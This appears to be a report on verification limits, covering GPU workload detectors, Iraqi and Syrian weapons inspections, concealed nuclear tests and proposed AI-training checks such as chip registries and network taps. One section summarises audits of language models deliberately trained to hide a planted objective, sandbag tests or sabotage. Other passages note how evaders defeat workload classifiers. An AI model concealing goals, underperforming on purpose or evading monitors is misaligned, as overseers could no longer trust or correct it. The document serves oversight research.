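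*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of evasion, because it learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five evasion strategies it had never seen. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. However, incomplete or corrupt recordings of permitted work can undermine the method. An inspected party would supply much of that material, so future tests should let the evader influence what the detector learns from.

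### Ten checks with the same blind spot

How much a verifier gains by repeating a check with a 43% detection rate depends on whether the misses are independent. If they are, the probability that at least one of ten checks catches a violation is 1 − 0.57^10, or about 99.6%. If a disguise fools the detector either every time or never, all ten checks give the same result, and detection stays at 43%.

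The truth could lie anywhere between these two figures, but the power-probe results suggest that misses are correlated. The fourth strategy had 170 recordings, ten for each of 17 models. If these were 170 independent trials, an interval centred on 68% would run from about 61% to 75%. The published interval of 48% to 88% is almost three times as wide, presumably because the detector caught disguised training nearly every time on some models and seldom on others. The correction for grouped cases from the section on sampling gives a rough estimate of 0.8 for the correlation between recordings of the same model. With a correlation that high, nine more recordings of the same job would add little information, and an evader who had rehearsed would choose a model and a disguise that reliably pass.

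More checks help when they fail for different reasons. The wall-socket measurements are promising because some disguises that changed the GPU's readings left a trace elsewhere in the computer. To measure how much a second method adds, testers would have to run both methods on the same disguised jobs and count how many get past both.

### False alarms in a busy data centre

A false alarm rate of 3.06% produces about 30,600 false alarms per million compliant workloads. At an hour each, investigating them would take one person around 17 years of work. If ten hidden training runs were mixed in with those workloads and the monitor caught all ten, only about one alarm in 3,000 would be real.

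That calculation assumes one verdict per workload. Rahman and Tajdari scored their main test on 30-second windows, so the rate may apply to each window. An honest hour-long job contains 120 windows, so if errors were independent, 98% of such jobs would set off at least one alarm. Errors within a job are probably far from independent, but a practical monitor would still have to wait for a persistent pattern before raising an alarm. Someone would then have to remeasure its detection rate under that rule.

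Repeating a check catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. If any single alarm counted, ten independent checks would raise detection from 43% to 99.6%, but they would also flag about 27% of compliant workloads. Requiring two checks with independent errors to agree would cut false alarms from 30,600 per million to about 940, but it would also lower detection from 43% to 18%.

Kimpson reports one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a GPU. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. But one alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about one alarm every 350 hours to one every 1.6 hours, or about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour across the data centre.

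Monitoring many GPUs together could make disguised training easier to detect. A large training run occupies hundreds or thousands of GPUs for weeks. If a monitor caught each of 1,000 GPUs independently 43% of the time, it would flag about 430 of them, compared with about 31 if all were running legitimate workloads. The pattern would be obvious even though no single alarm was convincing. But all 1,000 would probably use the same disguise, and one that evaded detection on the first GPU might evade it on the rest. An unusual but legitimate inference job could likewise set off alarms across all the GPUs it uses. Tests on eight GPUs can't show how often either would happen.

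An alarm also indicates only that the chip seems to be training something. In the running example, training is legal if the operator has declared it or it is below the threshold, so inspectors would have to compare each alarm with the declarations and estimate the size of the run before they had any evidence of a violation.

### Looking for a planted objective in a model

Some rules concern how a finished model is disposed to behave. A power meter can't measure this, and the model itself may hide it. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that its researchers had planted in a model.

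Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from the software that grades answers during training, even at the expense of what users wanted, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had samples of its training data and its weights, which are its internal numerical values, found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages through the ordinary interface, and it failed despite extensive efforts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

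The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but the sample is tiny. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and the fourth team may have failed for reasons other than its access. All four teams examined the same model, so the exercise does not measure how often auditors would wrongly report a hidden objective in a model without one.

Human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, but an AI auditor can. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes one that solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. If the attempts had been independent and the pooling perfect, four copies would have been enough to reach about 42%, and 20 would have reached 94%. The copies tended to fixate on early guesses, which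 may be another case of a shared blind spot. Anthropic cautions that it developed the auditor on the puzzle used in the test, so the result may not carry over to other puzzles.

Later in 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the planted objective in a freely available model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Two questioning techniques that had sometimes exposed the original objective almost never exposed the rebuilt one, so a technique that works against one concealed objective can evidently fail against a close copy.

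*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared a set of models, some of which sandbagged (deliberately did badly on tests), and another team had to identify the sandbaggers. To win outright, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was, and a referee had to find their evidence clear enough. Auditors who could only question the models and read their answers failed to identify the sandbaggers.

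In the 2026 follow-up tests, the result depends strongly on concealment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, asked a human auditor to examine five models with the help of an AI assistant. The auditor identified all three that would sabotage Anthropic's work and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, so the test only shows how well the audit works against a model that isn't trying to pass.

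For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, planted one of 14 behaviours in each, and trained each model not to confess it. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a secret preference for one country's interests. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool. These rates are generous because the auditor could name ten candidates per attempt and succeeded if any of them was right. As in the 2025 exercise, the test included no models without a planted behaviour.

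Averages across models again hide the difficult cases. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51% on the easiest type of model to 22% on the hardest, with types defined by how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on some of the easier types. On the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points, and most lowered the auditor's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing on only one type of model could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder ones.

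Access to the models' internals helped less than it seemed to in 2025. On average, tools that used it did worse than the best tools that only prompted the model. One reason may be that the three successful human teams also had training data, which Anthropic found was important for solving the original puzzle. The AI auditor also used its tools poorly. It sometimes ignored a tool or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to claim faults they didn't have. The auditor then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22%.

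If a real audit would find a hidden behaviour only 22% of the time, a clean result would lower a 10% prior probability of such behaviour to about 8%. At the best tool's average detection rate of 58%, a clean result would lower it to about 4.5%. The detection rate depends on how well the model conceals its behaviour, which the auditors would not know in advance.

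## What arms-control inspections covered and what they missed

Arms inspectors rarely find out what they missed, unlike researchers who test a detector on violations they planted themselves. In a few cases, however, a war or a change of government later let outsiders search the sites and question the people who had worked there, so we can compare the outsiders' findings with the inspectors' reports.

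### Iraq before 1991

As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had to declare all its nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors came about twice a year, mainly to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. The reactor fuel there contained enough highly enriched uranium for about one bomb. The inspectors repeatedly found all the declared material in place, including at their last inspection before the war, in November 1990.

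The routine inspectors were right about the fuel, but they missed a weapons programme. After the war, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq, and its inspectors discovered that thousands of people had worked for years to enrich uranium and design a weapon. Some of this work was at sites Iraq had never declared, and some was at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings near those the inspectors visited. Iraq's declaration had been correct but badly incomplete. The routine inspections had zero coverage (*c* in the earlier formula) of the undeclared programme.

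Even the declared fuel was less secure than the clean results suggested. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract the uranium from it and build a single weapon within months. Inspectors would have noticed missing fuel on their next visit, but visits were six months apart, so that might have been too late. Bombing in January 1991 ended the effort, and the IAEA learned of it only in 1995, after a senior Iraqi official defected.

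The IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, and allowed the agency to request a special inspection if it doubted Iraq's declaration. But the agency had never used this power to search for an undeclared site. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared facilities, and they had little information about the rest of the country that would have justified asking for wider access.

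In 1992, IAEA inspectors checking what North Korea had declared found evidence that it had left something out. Chemical analysis of their samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency's board found it in breach.

The Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, gave inspectors more ways to find such omissions. A state that accepts it must describe every building on a nuclear site and report its uranium mines, nuclear fuel cycle research, and manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors already at a site can ask to enter any other building there on two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of enriched uranium, and ask to take samples at places the state has not declared. Under these rules, Iraq would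 have had to describe the other buildings at Tuwaitha or lie about them, and inspectors could have checked what it said.

With the protocol, the IAEA began to check much more seriously whether a declaration was complete, and not just correct. Inspectors can't test completeness by random sampling because nobody has a list of undeclared sites to sample from. They depend on leads from satellite images, trade records, scientific publications and other governments' intelligence, and they can't calculate the chance that such a search would find a hidden plant. The value of *c* is now above zero but unknown.

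The protocol is also voluntary, and at the end of 2025 it was in force in 144 countries. Syria had not accepted it in 2007, when Israel bombed a building in the country's desert. The IAEA later judged that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and its board found Syria in breach in 2011.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria also left things out of its chemical weapons declaration, but the inspectors said so from early on. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a chemical attack killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspection body, oversaw the removal of the declared chemicals in 2014. OPCW's *Progress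 in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the chemicals removed that year have since been destroyed, along with all 27 declared production facilities.

The certification covered only what Syria had declared, as Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab affairs, pointed out. Some people on social media concluded from it that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

The OPCW found that Syria's declared chemical weapons stockpile was gone, but for over a decade it consistently reported that it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete. Since 2014 it has listed 26 outstanding issues, of which Syria had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

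The second finding did not lead inspectors to the missing weapons while Bashar al-Assad was in power. The convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member had used that right by the time his government fell in December 2024. As in Iraq before 1991, inspectors had broader powers on paper than in practice.

Syria's new government let OPCW teams in, and by late May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. Syria had originally declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. The OPCW judged that Syria might have to declare at least four of the locations its teams had visited.

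The share of declarable sites may be different among those that remain, because the teams did not choose locations at random. In May they visited sites they considered high priority. At several of these they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. The rockets included the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the discovery confirmed that the Assad government had withheld information, as Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reported.

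In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage sites for the new finds. In July, the OPCW's Executive Council restored the rights that the convention's member states had suspended in 2021, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described these steps to the Security Council in September and said that the inventories matched Syria's recent declarations (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Like the 2014 finding, this one concerns the correctness of the declarations, and the remaining gaps are mostly in their completeness.

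Sabrina Dallafior, who now heads the OPCW, said that a team had identified further equipment in early November, which had probably been used to make or deliver chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition reported. She told the convention's members that there had been "important progress", according to the newspaper's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

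The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reported that Russia's UN ambassador accused the OPCW of dragging out the case for more than a decade and expressed doubts about findings against the former government. The bombs and rockets are strong evidence that the OPCW was right to keep the case open, but they don't show that all 19 issues concealed weapons, since some may reflect lost or careless records. Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reported France's view that the find was only beginning to reveal how much Syria had hidden.

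The breakthrough seems to have come mainly from access. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and inspectors can interview former weapons experts and enter places previously closed to them. Verifiers can't count on such access when a government wants to hide something. Even a cooperative government may lose evidence. Syria's army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area that had already been reported to the OPCW.

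### Nuclear tests below the detection threshold

Inspections in Iraq were limited mainly by where inspectors went, and in Syria by what the government declared. For nuclear tests, the most important limit is the size of the explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but its monitoring stations cannot detect the smallest ones everywhere. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to enter into force, says its network can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026).

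The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, that record is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%. More importantly, North Korea announced those tests, so they are poor evidence of how well the network would detect a small explosion that a state was trying to hide.

A state might hide a nuclear test by muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises the findings of a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report on how well this works. The largest recorded reduction in an explosion's apparent size is a factor of 70, in salt, which would make a 500-tonne explosion look like one of about 7 tonnes. In hard rock, the report expected a factor of only 20 to 40, so the same explosion would look like 12 to 25 tonnes.

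The dispute is about whether a state could rely on a cavity to weaken the signal. The factor of 70 comes from a 380-tonne American test in 1966, in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had created. An evader starting from scratch would have to excavate a suitable cavity without attracting attention and keep the radioactive gases in. It also couldn't be sure beforehand how much the cavity would weaken the signal, which the academy considered a difficult technical challenge. But the evader needs to succeed only once and may have years to prepare.

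The academy also judged in its report that an evader in Asia would have to keep a test below 1,000 tonnes, even in a fully effective cavity, to hold the chance of detection by open networks to 10% or less. That figure is more useful than the general threshold of 500 tonnes because it accounts for evasion and comes with a probability. It suggests that a large concealed test would be very risky, but that a test of a few hundred tonnes might escape detection.

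In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department official responsible for arms control, alleged that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to conceal it. He also said that China had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later gave the time of the alleged test as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as about 2.75. A seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded the signal, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026).

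A rough calculation shows that the allegation is at least physically consistent. Seismologists often use this relation for explosions in hard rock, where *Y* is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A magnitude of 2.75 implies a yield of about 5 tonnes without a cavity. If decoupling in rock reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be about 110 to 220 tonnes. The relation between magnitude and yield is less reliable for such small explosions. The calculation also assumes the event was an explosion, so it can't show whether it was an earthquake.

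The test-ban organisation first said, on 6 February, that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February it added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but that both were far below 500 tonnes and the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first could easily have believed that the instruments had recorded nothing.

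CTBTO's locations for the two events are about 60 km apart, and location estimates for signals this weak are uncertain. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, independently found a small signal from the region at the alleged time. The signal had some features of an explosion, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar when most of the evidence comes from one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

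Other evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the American think tank CSIS, found no indicators of a test on that date in images of the test site. But a deliberately concealed underground test might leave few signs in such images. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) takes the American assessment seriously, partly because members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed it. Their silence is weak support, since they may have had other reasons for it.

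China calls the accusation groundless and says Washington is inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The charge did come a few months after President Trump announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. The timing is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't make the allegation false.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives three possible reasons why the network did not report a test. The explosion was too small for the network to detect, analysts missed a signal that the network had recorded, or there was no explosion. The first would be a limit of coverage and the second a problem of recognition, *r*. Kitov looked for small events by comparing the shapes of seismic waves. According to a 2020 study that Liang cites, comparison with recordings of past tests may lower the detection threshold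 at known test sites to a few tonnes. A single worldwide threshold therefore omits large differences between places, and an evader would presumably look for a site without such recordings.

The treaty allows on-site inspections of doubtful events like this one, but only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Even if inspectors could go to the site now, more than six years after the event, much of the evidence they might have found early on may have disappeared.

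### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

A verifier can also give too little weight to a clean result. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. UNMOVIC, the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, before it withdrew in March 2003. The IAEA carried out a further 237 nuclear inspections at 148 sites.

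The inspectors found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They did find some empty chemical warheads, and missiles that could fly further than the permitted 150 km. Iraq destroyed about 70 of the missiles under supervision before the inspectors left. So the inspections could evidently detect some kinds of violation, even fairly small ones.

Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had not accounted for many banned items. He warned against concluding that they still existed but could not rule it out. In March he said the remaining work would take months, not years. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

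Several governments had given the inspections little weight from the start. In August 2002, before inspectors had returned, US Vice President Dick Cheney said that their return would provide no assurance of Iraqi compliance. There were reasons to be suspicious. Iraq had deceived inspectors in 1991 and for years afterwards. It claimed to have destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, but it had done so without inspectors present and had kept poor records. In March 2003, UNMOVIC completed a list of unresolved issues that was over 170 pages long.

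A government that was 90% sure of hidden weapons, and gave the inspections an even chance of finding them, should still have been about 82% sure after a clean result. But some of the inspected sites were places where intelligence agencies thought the weapons might be. Blix later recalled that inspectors visited about three dozen such sites, found anything of interest at only three, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any. Finding no weapons at these sites should have lowered the government's confidence more than finding none at the same number of other sites, because it was evidence against the intelligence behind much of the 90% as well as evidence that the sites themselves were clean.

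After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,000 people, searched the country with more access than any peacetime inspector could expect. In its main report, published in 2004, the group said it had found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, though Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to resume weapons work after sanctions ended.

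In 2014, the *New York Times* reported that American and Iraqi troops had found about 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. All dated from before 1991, and many were badly corroded, but some still injured soldiers. The UN inspectors had reported only that they had seen no evidence of prohibited stocks or active programmes. That finding held up well, though a broader claim that Iraq had no chemical weapons would have been wrong.

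The failure changed how US intelligence analysts work. Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring standards for analysis. In 2005, a presidential commission reported that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. A directive in 2007 required analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. The Security Council closed UNMOVIC the same year, without a permanent successor.

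Iraq and Syria both left inspectors with long lists of unresolved questions. At least some of the gaps in Syria's declarations concealed weapons, while most of those in Iraq's turned out to reflect undocumented destruction and poor records. An unexplained gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but a verifier can't tell from the gap alone whether the country is hiding weapons.

### How much verification is enough

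Every one of these mechanisms could miss something, so governments have to decide how much they can tolerate missing. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, gave the best-known answer in 1988, when the US Senate was considering a treaty to eliminate American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. He called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union any benefit from it.

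His formula depends on the size of a violation, the time needed to find it, and the ability to respond. It doesn't require certainty or the detection of every breach. This standard is reasonable because larger violations are usually easier to detect, as the sampling calculations showed, so the violations most likely to escape are the ones that matter least. Supporters can also point out that, without an agreement, the other side could do the same thing openly and on a larger scale.

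According to the academy's 2012 report on the test ban, explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and with simple, low-yield weapons. Those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help a state improve some designs and confirm that certain compact weapons work. By Nitze's standard, a network that misses such tests may still be good enough if these gains would not threaten another country before it could respond.

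Other people treat any feasible evasion as disqualifying. Their position has merit because nobody can be sure in advance which violations will be significant. China has carried out 45 known nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China might learn much more from a few small secret tests than the United States would. For some weapons, a single hidden item could be significant. If one side complies strictly while the other exploits every gap, the agreement itself may create an imbalance.

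Detection may also fail to produce a response. The OPCW warned for years that Syria's declaration had gaps. In 2017, Syrian forces attacked the town of Khan Sheikhoun with sarin, according to a joint OPCW–UN investigation, and the bombs found in 2026 were of a type similar to the one used there. Other governments knew before the attack that something was probably missing, but knowing this did not prevent it. Nitze's formula requires an effective response, so the Syrian case would fail his test too. Critics can still reasonably say that governments tend to assume a response will follow and argue only about detection.

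Much of the disagreement comes down to how bad an undetected violation would be. Let *v* be the chance that the other side cheats, and *D* the chance of detecting this in time. Let *B* be what a government gains from the agreement if the other side complies, and *L* what it loses, compared with having no agreement, if the other side cheats successfully. If timely detection leaves the government no worse off than it would have been without an agreement, the agreement is worth having when

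(1 − *v*)*B* > *v*(1 − *D*)*L*

With a 10% chance of cheating and a 90% chance of timely detection, the agreement is worthwhile unless *L* is more than 90 times *B*. With the 32% detection rate from the earlier inspection game, the limit falls to about 13 times *B*. Nitze's standard is meant to keep *L* small by ensuring that any undetected violation is minor. Someone who rejects an agreement over a single possible evasion is in effect claiming that *L* is enormous, and ought to defend that claim as well as show that the evasion is feasible.

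Seismometers can help estimate *D*, but they can't measure the other three quantities. Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who has written a history of nuclear verification, makes a similar argument. As Daley summarises it, technical evidence limits the plausible range of views, because instruments have known detection limits, evasion has drawbacks, and false alarms have measurable rates. Within that range, political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

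American policy in the 1980s fits her argument. In 1987, the United States proposed a right to inspect almost any suspicious site at short notice under the missile treaty. It retreated when the Soviet Union showed that it might accept, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right at sensitive American sites. The technology had not changed, but the Americans now had to weigh the value of inspections against the secrets they would reveal. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. In 1999 it rejected the test ban by 51 to 48, with doubts about verification among the main objections.

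A stricter standard usually requires more access, and with some technologies that access is especially likely to expose legitimate secrets. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare fixed missiles with biological weapons. Missile silos are large and fairly easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections, though negotiators also disagreed about biodefence and export controls.

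Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training. Opponents of an agreement could present each imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. Some demands for better monitoring would be attempts to kill the agreement, while others would point to real defects. To help tell them apart, one can ask critics how large the violation would be, how likely it is to escape detection, and what the evader would have to spend or give up. Supporters, too, should have to say which violations they are prepared to miss, because they could excuse a weak mechanism by calling whatever it misses insignificant.

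Governments can settle some verification standards before a result is disputed. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is largely a technical estimate of how much someone would need for a bomb, while its choice between a 20% and a 90% detection probability is a policy decision. Both are written down, so a state can object to either before anyone is accused. No comparable standard existed for the magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur. The test-ban treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but its monitoring network has a detection threshold, and the governments involved have never agreed how to treat a signal below it.

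## What proposed AI checks cover and what they leave out

Later searches in Iraq and Syria revealed what inspectors had missed. No agreement limits AI training yet, so nobody has been able to test AI checks this way, and we can only estimate a proposed check's coverage from its design.

Most proposals concentrate on computing hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes it as one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because nobody can build frontier AI without it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared the measures in eight proposals and found plenty of ideas for controlling chips in monitored facilities, but less attention to keeping new chips from going elsewhere or to finding chips that are already hidden.

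The table compares seven kinds of check, each assumed to work as designed, with six activities that might worry the other government. Some of these activities, such as a run below the threshold, may not break any rule.

| Check | Hidden data centre | Unregistered chips | Run below the threshold | Run split among providers or countries | Exempt military use | Banned use of a permitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
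| Chip registry and location checks | Only that chips are missing | Only as a shortfall | No | No | No | No |
| On-site inspection | Only with a lead | At visited sites | From records | One piece at a time | No | No |
| Network taps with re-computation | No | No | Yes | If every site has taps | No | Yes |
| Workload monitoring | No | No | That training occurred | One piece at a time | No | No |
| Proof of which model ran | No | No | No | No | No | No |
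| Satellite and energy surveillance | If large | No | No | No | The building only | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | If someone talks | If someone talks | If someone talks | If someone talks | If someone talks | If someone talks |

### Checks on chips and sites

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and because separate sites can increasingly train a model together. A chip could confirm its location by exchanging signed messages with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. This would expose many chips that had been moved abroad, but it couldn't distinguish two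 data centres in the same region. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret signing key could fake its location.

A registry can't locate chips that never entered it. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a case in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that was redirecting them to China. If inspectors can compare the registry with the factories' output, they can tell that chips are missing, but not where they are.

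With existing technology, inspectors could start visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technical methods, most of which need years of further work. But inspectors can search an undeclared site only if they have a lead and a right to enter. Workload monitoring covers only chips that have a monitor, and even there the hardest evasion strategies reduced detection to 43%, or to 6% when the evader had studied the classifier.

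If a developer splits a run among several cloud companies, each company may see only a piece below the threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, presents a way to detect customers who split or modify jobs to avoid regulation. The method relies on what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities. Under a treaty, however, the providers might be helping their own government cheat.

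### How the network taps work

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. In Cankaya's design, taps record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI servers without showing any of it to the verifier. For inference, a group could be as small as a few hundred chips. The process has six steps:

1. The tap computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each batch of traffic. It doesn't interpret the contents.
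2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier through an optical fibre. A simple glass splitter gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and lists what each stretch of it was for. As with the committed workload records in the running example, it can't alter the traffic unnoticed.
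4. At any later date, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching traffic to an isolated evaluation room inside its own data centre.
5. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes and re-run the declared work to see whether it gives the same output. They then screen it for anything the agreement forbids. Cankaya recommends at least three sets of computers, one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
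6. The computers compare their verdicts, and only the agreed minimum of information leaves the room.

The operator fails the check if it can't produce traffic that matches a hash. If re-running the work gives a different output, the parties have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the computers' results differ, and in that case no result leaves the room.

Even sparse sampling could be enough to find a large undeclared job. Suppose such a job produced 5,000 batches of traffic and the verifier picks one hash in 1,000. The chance that the verifier misses all 5,000 batches is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the traffic passed a tap and whether the computers would recognise the violation.

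Of the checks in the table, only the taps, interviews and whistleblowers cover banned uses of a permitted model. The evaluation computers can examine both the prompts and the model's responses. Cankaya considers such use the hardest violation to detect, because the model is allowed and deciding what counts as a banned use can be complicated. But the verifier can screen old records again with better software, so an evader would have to anticipate checks that don't exist yet.

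### What a clean tap result takes for granted

Taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication with the AI chips, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out. Cankaya therefore assumes extensive physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors would continuously watch the perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they touch. Other sensors would look for radio or sound signals that might carry data past the taps. Inspectors would also examine other components at random. His draft leaves out how to install all this securely.

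A clean result depends on every one of these assumptions, however many hashes the verifier checks.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing taps on all the wires that carry information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps are meant to make it infeasible to secretly send out the results of an undisclosed job through those wires. They do not prevent the job from running, and guards have to catch anyone who carries the results out on a storage device.

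Training is harder to monitor this way than inference because chips working on the same run exchange huge amounts of data. Either the monitored group has to include the whole cluster, or the taps have to handle much faster internal connections. Cankaya expects the taps would have to sample this traffic, and engineers are still studying whether simple optical taps can work at those speeds.

A reader commenting on Cankaya's paper asked whether the design would rule out training across several data centres, since data sent from one to another might also go to chips that nobody monitors. The reader suggested monitoring every authorised site and requiring the hashes of data leaving one site to match those of data entering another. That could work for declared sites, but it still depends on all the data passing through taps.

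### A proof about one reply

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several collaborators, supports a much stronger but much narrower claim. It produces a cryptographic proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A customer could use it to check that a provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator could confirm that the model it tested is the one in use.

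The operator first commits to the model's weights, which took about 39 minutes for the test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, but each reply needs its own proof. One NVIDIA H100, a widely used chip, can generate proofs for about 110 tokens (word fragments) per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check.

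Proving a reply took about 72 times as much computation per chip as ordinary inference on average, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Proving every reply would take far too much computation for a large service, but an operator could commit to all its replies and prove a random sample. At the average overhead, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computation, and proving one in 100 would add 72%.

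The formal proof also doesn't fully cover the software. The system exists as a paper, a protocol in the proof assistant Lean, and running code, and the developers don't promise that all three match. People still have to check the Lean statements by hand. The Lean version of the verifier agreed with the faster everyday version on every test proof, but that is evidence only about those proofs. The program that generates the proofs is not formally verified.

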